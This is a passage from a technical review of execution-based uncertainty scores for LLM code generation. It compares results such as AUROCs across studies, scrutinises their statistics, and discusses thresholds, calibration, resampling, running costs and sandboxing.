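| MBPP | 257 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| HumanEval-X, Python | 164 | 0.751 | 0.757 |
| HumanEval-X, Java | 164 | 0.740 | 0.745 |
| HumanEval-X, C++ | 164 | 0.796 | 0.804 |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
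| LiveCodeBench, temperature 0.2 | 1,055 | 0.780 | 0.779 |
| LiveCodeBench, temperature 0.6 | 1,055 | 0.826 | 0.844 |
| LiveCodeBench, temperature 0.8 | 1,055 | 0.837 | 0.853 |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 1,055 | 0.778 | 0.769 |

(SDE's Java figure is 0.748 in the paper's comparison of inputs with and without seeds.)

The scores predict correctness in all three languages, but the table is weak evidence that they predict it better in C++. With 164 tasks, an AUROC has a standard error of at least about 0.03, and the gap between Python and C++ is 0.047.

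Higher temperatures improve prediction, as they did for incoherence. The first program also changes with the temperature, so the successes and failures to predict differ somewhat between rows.

On MBPP, SDE and DSDE have practically equal AUROCs, but SDE correlates more strongly with the share of tests passed (−0.480 versus −0.434). On LiveCodeBench, DSDE is better on both measures.

SDE's largest lead over DSDE is on DeepSeek-Coder-V2, but the difference of 0.009 is small enough to be chance. He et al. suggest that this model's first sample is often unrepresentative of the others. That can't be the whole explanation, because DSDE should flag a program that behaves unlike the others. An unrepresentative first sample hurts DSDE only if it is often correct.

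The lowest figures come from BigCodeBench, even after He and colleagues replaced exact matching of outputs with predicates. They call their evaluation the first "repository-scale" test of this kind of uncertainty, which is an overstatement because each BigCodeBench task asks for a single function. A developer can't infer from the 0.668 how well the scores would predict correctness on a change that spans several files.

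Rathnasuriya and Yang left BigCodeBench out of their AUROC comparison because some of their four small models produced too few passing programs for a stable estimate. The models solved between 6.5% and 23.8% of the benchmark.

### Code-MUE on four kinds of task

Ren and colleagues tested Code-MUE on eight models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The benchmarks were HumanEval, MBPP, QuixBugs (repairing a faulty program) and CodeNet (translating a program into another language).

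| Benchmark | Problems | Range of AUROC | Average | Beats every baseline for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeNet | 200 | 0.657–0.906 | 0.84 | 8 of 8 models |
| MBPP | 200 | 0.787–0.900 | 0.85 | 8 of 8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.638–0.919 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| QuixBugs | 40 | 0.541–0.821 | 0.68 | 3 of 8 |

Code-MUE has a higher AUROC than every baseline that doesn't run the code in 26 of the 32 settings, and it ties for the highest in one more. In Ren and colleagues' results, its AUROC is above 0.85 in only 10 of the 16 settings on CodeNet and MBPP, although they write that it was "consistently" above 0.85 on both.

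They attribute the weak results on QuixBugs to its small size, and the pass rates support this explanation. GPT-4.1-mini had a pass@5 of 96.66% on the 40 problems. Since a problem that no sample solves has a pass@5 of zero, at most one problem can have gone unsolved. The AUROC is then the share of the other 39 problems that score lower than that one. The best baseline's 0.744 corresponds to 29 of 39. One unsolved problem can't produce Code-MUE's 0.742, so the difference between the two must be due to rounding or an error. By the same reasoning, GPT-4.1-mini left at most three HumanEval problems unsolved, and its AUROC of 0.841 there depends on those few problems.

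Few problems count as failures because Ren and colleagues, when computing AUROC, treat a problem as solved if any of the 100 samples passes. If three samples pass and 97 fail in different ways, Code-MUE's score is high, which is appropriate because a user will probably receive a wrong program. But the problem counts as solved, so the high score lowers the AUROC.

This target puts any score that measures variety at a disadvantage, because varied samples have more chances to include a correct one. On CodeNet, a baseline that measures variety in the programs' text had an AUROC below 0.5 for all eight models, meaning it was typically higher on solved problems. On the same programs, however, it was negatively correlated with pass@1 for all eight models, as an uncertainty score should be. For GPT-4.1-mini, the AUROC was 0.376 and the correlation was −0.215.

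### A correlation of −0.98 with a yes-or-no label

Code-MUE's uncertainty scores have Spearman correlations with pass@1 as strong as −0.987. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so −1 would mean that pass@1 always falls as uncertainty rises. Ren and colleagues define pass@1 as a binary indicator of whether the returned program passes all the tests. With a binary label, a correlation that strong is impossible unless many uncertainty scores are tied.

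Suppose *n* problems all have different scores, so their ranks run from 1 to *n*, and a share *p* of them pass. The best possible score ranks every pass below every failure. The average ranks of the two groups then differ by *n*/2, and the covariance between rank and label has a size of *p*(1−*p*)*n*/2. Correlation is covariance divided by both standard deviations, which are about *n*/√12 for the ranks and √(*p*(1−*p*)) for the label. This gives

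|ρ| ≤ √(3*p*(1−*p*)).

The limit is highest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 0.866. Of the 32 reported correlations, 13 are stronger than that. The HumanEval results make the problem especially clear:

| Model | Pass@1 | Strongest possible correlation without ties | Reported correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.7% | −0.83 | −0.695 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.8% | −0.86 | −0.788 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 66.5% | −0.82 | −0.829 |
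| Claude 3 Haiku | 66.5% | −0.82 | −0.827 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4% | −0.75 | −0.870 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 85.6% | −0.61 | −0.962 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 89.9% | −0.52 | −0.985 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.1% | −0.41 | −0.987 |

Tied scores would allow a higher correlation. If every passing problem scored exactly zero and every failing one scored above zero, the strongest possible correlation would be √(3*p*/(1+*p*+*p*²)), where *p* is the pass rate, or 0.999 for GPT-4.1-mini. Ren and colleagues don't mention ties, though many problems may well score zero. But ties could explain the reported correlation only if the scores separated passing from failing problems almost perfectly, which is hard to reconcile with the pass rates. GPT-4.1-mini's pass rate rises from 94.1% with one sample to 97.6% with five, which requires at least about ten problems to have both passing and failing samples. For those problems,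 whether the returned program passes depends partly on chance, so no score could predict it that well.

More plausibly, they used the share of the 100 samples that pass, also called pass@1. This share takes many values, so the limit for a binary label doesn't apply. That would explain why the correlation grows stronger as pass@1 rises, even though the limit for a binary label falls.

If the pass rate and the uncertainty score come from the same 100 programs, part of the correlation between them is built in. Suppose that all correct programs behave alike and that every wrong program behaves differently from all the others. Code-MUE's score is then 0.06 if 95 programs are correct, 0.58 if 50 are and 0.95 if 10 are. The score always falls as the pass rate rises, so the correlation must be −1. A wrong behaviour shared by many samples can break this pattern, so a correlation of −0.987 suggests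 that GPT-4.1-mini rarely had a dominant wrong behaviour on HumanEval. The correlation doesn't measure how accurately the score predicts whether a particular program works.

### Comparing figures from different papers

DSDE's Spearman correlation of −0.461 for Claude Opus 4.5 is not directly comparable to Code-MUE's −0.987. DSDE had to predict the share of tests passed by a single program, and 83% of Claude's programs passed every test. With so many ties in the target, even a perfect score with no ties of its own could reach a correlation of only about −0.66.

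Problems remain even when two papers share a model, a benchmark and a measure. He and colleagues and Bouchard and colleagues both report AUROCs for GPT-4o-mini on the same 1,055 LiveCodeBench tasks:

| Score | Study | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of LLM-judged clusters | Bouchard and colleagues | 0.859 |
| DSDE | He and colleagues | 0.844 |
| Least certain token of one program | Bouchard and colleagues | 0.779 |
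| Textual and structural similarity (CodeBLEU) | Bouchard and colleagues | 0.766 |
| HonestCoder | He and colleagues | 0.646 |
| Entropy of LLM-judged clusters | He and colleagues | 0.607 |
| DiffTrust | He and colleagues | 0.534 |

Entropy over LLM-judged clusters appears both at the top of the table and near the bottom. Its two versions differ by 0.25, so the 0.015 gap between the top two rows is no reason to prefer one to the other. The studies also differ in temperature and target.

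The table raises doubt about DSDE's lead over its baselines. CodeBLEU, which never runs the code, scored well above all three baselines that He and colleagues chose. Without seeds from the benchmark's own tests, DSDE's AUROC falls to 0.787, close to the 0.779 that Bouchard and colleagues got from the token probabilities of one program. Running both methods on the same programs would show whether they perform similarly.

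Papers that use the same benchmark don't always test the same tasks either. Ren and colleagues used 200 MBPP problems, He and colleagues used 257, Valentin and colleagues used 426, and *Code Is More Than Text* used 500. The prompts or the tests must differ as well, because GPT-4.1-mini solved 58% of Ren and colleagues' problems, while Spiess and colleagues reported about 72% for the much older GPT-3.5.

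The effects of sample size are just as hard to compare. With three programs and three inputs per task, DSDE still had an AUROC of 0.783 for GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench. Code-MUE's average AUROC was 0.782 with 100 programs, 0.765 with 25 and 0.635 with five. Code-MUE may need more samples, but it also had to predict something harder, because five programs give little evidence about whether any of 100 will pass.

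### The missing ablation

None of these results shows how much crashes and timeouts contribute to predicting correctness. DSDE's AUROC of 0.844 reflects every kind of disagreement between programs, and may come mostly from programs that return different values.

An ablation could isolate the failures by computing the same score three times from the same runs:

- **Removed:** two programs are compared only on the inputs where both return a value.
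- **Merged:** every exception and timeout counts as the same outcome, "failed".
- **Kept apart:** each type of exception is a separate outcome, and so is a timeout.

The difference between "removed" and "merged" is the value of knowing that a run failed. The difference between "merged" and "kept apart" is the value of knowing how. For the five-program example, DSDE with its default costs comes out as follows:

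| Program shown | Wrong outcomes | Removed | Merged | Kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| P3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| P4 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| P5 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Leaving out the failures gives P3 the same score as P1, even though P3 crashed. Merging all failures into one category is enough to separate the two programs. Distinguishing exception types changes the scores but doesn't improve the ranking. The five programs are invented, so this table isn't evidence about real programs, though the same table for a thousand tasks would be.

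The "removed" version needs a rule for pairs of programs that never both return a value, and it should use the same first programs and tests as the others. Adding the share of runs that fail as another score would show how well failures predict errors without comparing programs.

No published study seems to have tested treating all failures as one type. He and colleagues came closest when they fitted failure costs. In four of their six settings, the learned cost was the same for two matching errors as for two different ones, which hints that the type of error adds little. But they still used error types to form the clusters, so they never fully merged the failures. Ren and colleagues also keep exception types separate without testing what happens when they are merged.

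The effect may be hard to detect on LiveCodeBench, where many of the failures occur on inputs that crash every program. A benchmark with more failures on valid inputs would be a better test, such as one that uses a library or programming language the model knows poorly.

### Newer models and larger programs

These studies include no results for models released in the second half of 2026. The strongest model He and colleagues tested was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Rathnasuriya and Yang published in October 2026 but used only open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, because they needed access to the models' internals.

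The results for Claude Opus 4.5 are a reason not to assume that the scores will also predict correctness for stronger models. DSDE did well on the hard tasks, where the model still failed many, but was useless on the easy ones, where the model failed about one in twenty. More tasks would be easy in this sense for a better model. If all its samples mostly share the remaining errors, AUROC would fall as pass rates rise. AUROC could stay high if the model makes more varied mistakes on harder tasks.

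The scores are also almost untested on code that spans several files or that an agent writes over many steps. Bouchard and colleagues say they tested neither. Ren and colleagues describe one case from a real repository, a class from the Python library requests. They sampled 20 versions from GPT-4.1-nano, split each into its methods and scored only `get_adapter`, which could run on its own. The uncertainty was low, at 0.09, and 18 of the 20 versions behaved correctly. Code that changes a database or depends on other files has no simple returned value to compare, and a crash may come from the surrounding project instead of the new code.

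## Using the score to accept, reject or choose a program

AUROC measures how well a score ranks many tasks, but a coding tool has to decide what to do with one program at a time. It can show the program, withhold it or ask the model for another. The simplest rule is to show the program if its uncertainty score *U* ≤ τ, where τ is a chosen threshold. Functional clustering applies such a rule to the share of sampled programs in the largest cluster.

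### Error rates and the risk–coverage curve

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that the rule accepts. The false discovery rate, which matters more to a user, is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose a model writes 50 correct and 50 wrong programs, and the rule accepts 30 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones. The false acceptance rate is 5/50, or 10%, and the false discovery rate is 5/35, or 14%.

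A risk–coverage curve shows what happens at every possible threshold. Coverage is the share of tasks for which the tool shows a program, and risk is the error rate among those programs. To draw the curve, we order the tasks from the lowest score to the highest and calculate the risk at each level of coverage. If the programs in 5th, 8th, 9th and 10th place out of ten are wrong, some points on the curve are:

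| Coverage | Wrong programs shown | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| 100% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

A score unrelated to correctness would give a roughly flat line at 40%. Ren and colleagues drew these curves for HumanEval and compared the areas under them, where smaller is better. Code-MUE had a smaller area than the baselines, none of which run the code. Withholding the most uncertain 10% to 20% of programs reduced the error rate sharply. The area also depends on how often the model fails, so it is a fair way to compare scores for one model but not across models with different pass rates.

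### DSDE with a 5% limit

He et al. tested a threshold rule on GPT-4o-mini's LiveCodeBench programs. They chose the threshold on four-fifths of the tasks, aiming for the highest accuracy with a false acceptance rate of at most 5% or 20%. They then applied it to the remaining tasks, and repeated this procedure five times.

| Limit | Score | Accuracy | Realised false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
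| 5% | SDE | 0.745 | 6.4% |
| 5% | DSDE | 0.745 | 6.4% |
| 20% | SDE | 0.734 | 6.9% |
| 20% | DSDE | 0.750 | 6.8% |

The rule's average false acceptance rate exceeded the 5% limit. The looser limit gave almost the same rate, so the table covers little more than one operating point.

SDE and DSDE have the same results under the 5% limit, including the standard deviations. A threshold of zero would explain this, because both scores are zero when all the programs form one behaviour cluster and positive otherwise. With that threshold, the rule would accept a program only if all ten samples behaved alike on all ten inputs, so the weights for crashes would make no difference. A zero threshold would also mean that 6.4% of the wrong programs came from tasks with a score of zero, and no threshold could have excluded those without rejecting every program.

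He and colleagues don't define accuracy, but it is probably the share of tasks on which the rule accepted a correct program or rejected a wrong one. Since GPT-4o-mini's first program was correct on 49% of the tasks, an accuracy of 0.745 means the rule accepted about 55% of the correct programs. The user would see a program for about 30% of the tasks, and 11% of those programs would be wrong, compared with 51% if the tool showed every first program.

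Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.095 across the five test sets, about three times what chance would produce with 211 tasks in each. The sets may have differed in difficulty, for instance if the tasks were split in the benchmark's order. If so, the same rule's accuracy can vary noticeably even within one benchmark.

### Moving a threshold to other tasks

A different pass rate alone can make a threshold fail on a new benchmark. Suppose the threshold accepts 55% of correct programs and 6.4% of wrong ones on every benchmark. Then 2% of accepted programs are wrong if the model solves 83% of its tasks, 11% if it solves 49%, and 21% if it solves 31%.

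The acceptance rates are unlikely to stay fixed. If more of the probe inputs are invalid, correct programs get higher scores and the rule rejects more of them. If the model repeats its mistakes more consistently, wrong programs get lower scores and the rule accepts more of them.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, tested what happens when a threshold from one benchmark is used on another. Their tool, CodeRefuser, decides whether a model should attempt a task. The model should refuse if three random samples have a more than 20% chance of all being wrong, which happens when pass@1 is below about 42%. The model writes 64 programs and 64 tests per task, and CodeRefuser computes either the largest cluster's share or the cluster entropy. It learns its thresholds from tasks with reference tests.

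The table shows the precision on HumanEval, meaning the share of refused tasks that the model should indeed have refused, for the version based on the largest cluster:

| Model | Thresholds from HumanEval | Thresholds from MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 72.0% | 66.7% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 61.4% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 73.3% | 40.6% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the thresholds transfer well, but precision fell by almost half for Qwen2.5-Coder. Part of the drop could be noise, because HumanEval is small and a strong model should refuse few of its tasks. They also report that the risk on accepted tasks, which their guarantee covers, stayed under control after the transfer.

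CodeRefuser treats crashes partly as a sign of invalid inputs, such as a negative number for a Fibonacci function. Before clustering, it tries to remove these inputs by dropping tests on which too many programs fail or the outputs vary too much. With thresholds from HumanEval, the filter raised precision for all four models, including from 44% to 73% for Qwen2.5-Coder. But it could also remove valid inputs on which the model is unsure, since varied outputs are what cluster entropy measures.

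### What calibration requires

To calibrate a threshold, developers need tasks that have reliable tests and resemble those the tool will later be used on. They must also keep the model, temperature, number of samples, input generator and time limit the same, since changing any of these can change the scores.

Choosing a threshold also requires enough calibration tasks to leave a margin for chance. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2025) computes an upper confidence bound on the false discovery rate, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and chooses the most permissive threshold that keeps the bound below the target. If a threshold accepts 100 calibration programs and 3 are wrong, the observed rate is 3%, but the 95% upper bound is about 7.6%. For the bound to stay below 5%, at most one of the 100 can be wrong.

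Jeong and colleagues mainly used token probabilities as the score, but the procedure works with any score. On APPS problems, with a target error rate of 30%, it showed 34% of GPT-4o's programs and reduced the share that were wrong from 43% to 22%. On HumanEval, it showed only 16% of the programs, even though the initial error rate of 21% was already below the target. The calibration set was probably too small to establish that the others were safe to show. These experiments counted a program as correct if it passed about 65% of the generated tests, which is far more lenient than pass@1.

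Sometimes no threshold meets the target. The procedure in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) then reports that the risk level is unattainable. Even a perfect score has to withhold many programs if the model often fails. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives the minimum, which for a yes-or-no measure of correctness is

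(μ − α)/(1 − α),

where μ is the model's error rate and α the highest acceptable error rate among the programs shown. For α = 5% on LiveCodeBench, this is 48% of the programs for GPT-4o-mini and 13% for Claude Opus 4.5. Mistakes in the ranking add to these figures.

Another difficulty is that the same test runs may help produce both the score and the correctness label. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) examines this problem for SQL, where running the queries determines which ones are correct and which belong to the same cluster. A flaw in how the queries run can then affect both the clusters and the correctness labels, and the certified risk depends on how the researchers chose to check correctness.

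### Picking the most central program

A tool with many samples can also choose which one to show. Ren and colleagues pick the program with the highest eigenvector centrality in Code-MUE's agreement matrix *W*. A program's centrality *v* depends on how much it agrees with the others and on how central those others are:

λ*v*ᵢ = Σ *W*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of *W*. In the five-program example, if we set the highest centrality to 1, P1 and P2 have 1, P3 has 0.97, P4 has 0.62 and P5 has 0.52, so the method picks P1 or P2. Average agreement would not separate P3 from them, because all three have the same total agreement of 3.25. P3 gets part of its total from P4, which is less central.

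Unlike MBR-EXEC, this method can favour a program that crashes. If six of ten programs raise the same exception on every input, it picks one of the six.

Ren and colleagues report that the chosen program was often correct on more than 80% of the solvable tasks, and on more than 90% for strong models such as GPT-4.1-mini. A task is solvable if at least one of the 100 samples is correct. Counting only these tasks is a reasonable way to measure the choice itself, since no method can choose a correct program if there isn't one. But users don't know which tasks are solvable. If 80% of tasks are solvable and the method chooses correctly on 80% of those, users get a correct program on only 64% of all tasks.

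Counting only the solvable tasks also raises the accuracy of any method, including a random pick. On HumanEval, 94% of GPT-4.1-mini's programs are correct, so a random pick would be correct on at least 94% of the solvable tasks. An accuracy above 90% there could therefore be no better than picking at random.

### Sampling again when the score is high

A tool could respond to a high score by discarding the program and asking for another. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, tried this with three models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. They first compared five estimators:

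- the average entropy of the tokens;
- the model's stated confidence;
- token entropy across several differently worded prompts;
- a probe, which is a small neural network that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its samples would behave differently;
- P(True), which they define as the share of samples that pass the tests.

Only P(True) runs code at decision time, and it needs the tests that an uncertainty score is supposed to replace. Rakasi and colleagues used the probe for the self-correction experiments because it takes little compute. Its training labels came from clusters that symbolic execution produced, but using the probe doesn't require running any code.

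One policy generated new programs until the probe's score fell below a threshold, with at most five attempts. Another generated new programs until one passed the tests, with the same limit. These are the shares of tasks solved:

| Benchmark and model | First program | New samples guided by the probe | New samples guided by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Llama 3.2 3B | 39% | 29% | 45% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 81% | 77% | 87% |
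| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 61% | 58% | 87% |
| BigCodeBench, Llama 3.2 3B | 27% | 24% | 37% |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 30% | 26% | 37% |
| BigCodeBench, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 18% | 24% | 38% |

The probe made results worse in five of the six cases. The abstract on the conference's website, listed under Lalwani, Rakasi and colleagues, gives 11 of 12, but the paper's tables contain only six. A third policy used the probe before generation to decide whether to change the decoding method, and it lowered accuracy in four of six cases.

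The evidence that the probe does harm is weak, and it is safer to conclude that it didn't help. The HumanEval results cover only 31 problems, so two of the three losses there are one problem each. Across all six cases, the probe policy solved 7 fewer tasks out of 558. The gains from the tests are less impressive than they look, because the same tests were apparently also used to judge which programs were correct. In that case, a policy that keeps every passing program and retries the rest can't do worse than the first attempt.

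A weak signal can lower accuracy when most first attempts are correct. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks, and the signal flags 15 of the 20 wrong programs and 21 of the 80 correct ones. If resampling the flagged programs fixes a third of the wrong ones and breaks a third of the correct ones, the model gains 5 tasks and loses 7.

Rakasi and colleagues did not test DSDE or any other score that compares samples by running them, so their result doesn't rule out sampling again when such a score is high. They suggest using estimators that need little compute to decide when to run tests that need more.

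### Running time

He and colleagues measured the time per LiveCodeBench task with GPT-4o-mini. Ren and colleagues reported times for Code-MUE in their own experiments.

| Method | Programs | Inputs | Sampling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSDE | 3 | 3 | not reported | 2 s |
| DSDE | 10 | 10 | 3 s | 5.7 s |
| HonestCoder | 10 | none | 3 s | 11 s |
| Semantic entropy with an LLM judge | 10 | none | 3 s | 13 s |
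| DiffTrust | 10 | 1,000 | 3 s | 27 s |
| Code-MUE | 5 | 20 | 3.7 s | 7.6 s |
| Code-MUE | 25 | 20 | 18.0 s | 21.9 s |
| Code-MUE | 100 | 20 | 51.5 s | 55.4 s |

Code-MUE takes about ten times as long as DSDE, mainly because it samples ten times as many programs. Excluding sampling time, Code-MUE takes 3.9 seconds and DSDE takes 2.7. DiffTrust spends about 20 of its 27 seconds running programs, so running them on fewer inputs would make it much faster.

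Ren and colleagues' figure for execution time may be too low. It works out to about 0.04 milliseconds per run, compared with about 27 milliseconds for DSDE.

Sampling ten GPT-4o programs for each of the 426 MBPP tasks cost $8.81 in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, or about 2 cents per task. Sampling fifty programs cost about 10 cents per task.

### How many programs and inputs are enough

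The studies seem to disagree about whether more samples help. For DSDE, He and colleagues found no clear gain beyond ten programs and ten inputs, but they tested larger numbers on only 50 tasks, too few to rule out a small gain. Three programs and three inputs kept 93% of the AUROC (0.783 against 0.844), but only 82% of the improvement over chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5.

Incoherence detected more errors on MBPP as the number of programs rose to 50, but on HumanEval the number detected levelled off after 25. Code-MUE's AUROC rose from 0.635 with five programs to 0.765 with 25, but improved little after that.

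Part of the explanation is that the scores have different jobs. Incoherence counts as detecting an error if it finds any disagreement at all, so a single unusual program can be enough. If a share *p* of a model's programs behave in one way and the rest in another, the probability that *m* samples include both behaviours is 1 − *p*^*m* − (1 − *p*)^*m*:

| Programs sampled | Rarer behaviour has a 5% share | Rarer behaviour has a 30% share |
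|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |
| 50 | 92% | almost 100% |

Ten samples already find nearly all the common disagreements, so going to fifty mostly reveals rare behaviours. For incoherence, each rare behaviour that exposes an error counts as a success. DSDE has to predict whether the first program is correct, and a rare mistake in another sample is of little use for that. Common disagreements matter more.

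Code-MUE's score is used to predict whether any of the samples passes, which can depend on a rare correct program. If 5% of a model's programs are correct, five samples include a correct one 23% of the time, 25 samples 72% and 100 samples 99%. This can be at most part of the explanation, because the correlation with pass@1 also strengthened, from −0.525 with five programs to −0.804 with 25. The score describes the whole distribution of a model's behaviour, and five programs give only a rough estimate of it.

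A tool could save time by sampling three programs first and sampling more only if they agree, since agreement among three is weak evidence that the model is sure. If the three clearly disagree, that is already a reason for caution. None of these studies tested such a scheme.

### Running untrusted code safely

Even the smallest of these budgets involves running code that nobody has read, so a tool needs a sandbox just as the experiments did.

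For tasks with side effects, the tool has to restore the same starting state before each run, in addition to isolating the programs. Suppose the task is to delete a customer's record from a database. The first program deletes it, and the second, equally correct, raises an exception because the record is gone. The score would show a disagreement that the test setup caused. The tool should also compare the final state of the database, along with the returned values. For actions it can't undo, such as sending an email or charging a card, it needs a simulated service that records each request without carrying it out.
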